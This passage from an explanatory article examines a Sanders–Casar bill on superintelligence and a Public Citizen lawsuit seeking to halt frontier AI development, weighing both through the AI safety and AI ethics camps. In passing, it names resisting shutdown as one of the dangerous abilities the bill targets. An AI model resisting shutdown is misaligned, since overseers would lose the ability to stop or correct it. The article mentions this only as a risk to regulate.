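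The definition of superintelligence is the bill's weakest part. The sponsors' summary includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that definition already, in which case the bill would outlaw products that many millions of people use. Common Dreams quotes a narrower version, under which a system must exceed human performance across most domains. A court would have to interpret that version too, but it probably wouldn't cover today's chatbots.

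Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, a requirement that resembles the licence Sam Altman proposed in 2023. If existing products stayed legal, the pause could protect the companies that now have the best models, because nobody could develop a better one while it lasted. Sanders and Casar don't intend to help those companies, but the rule could have one of the effects of entry-barrier capture without any company asking for it.

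The bill does little about the ethics camp's main concerns. Its principal measures address dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out cyberattacks, and Casar also drew attention to a ban on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. None of these would help a jobseeker rejected by a biased program, so progressives who want a law on hiring software will need a second bill. Sanders has campaigned separately on job losses, so the gap doesn't mean that he has lost interest in present harms.

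The Los Angeles Times gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. Trump had told the United Nations the day before that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The Democrats' victories in November improved the bill's prospects in Congress, though Trump could still veto it.

### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November, the consumer rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

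The suit therefore seeks something much of the safety camp wants, using a method the ethics camp prefers. Gebru and Lina Khan have both argued that existing law already applies to AI companies, and a consumer protection case tests that argument. The case also makes the companies' own warnings expensive for them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction simply helps them sell their products.

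The two camps would still argue the case differently. Someone who believes the warnings could say that the developers are unfairly exposing the public to a danger they themselves describe. Someone who agrees with Bender that the warnings are unsubstantiated could say that the companies are misleading customers about their products. Either argument might succeed under a law against unfair practices, but only the first is a good reason to stop development. If the companies are exaggerating, the natural remedy is to make them correct their claims.
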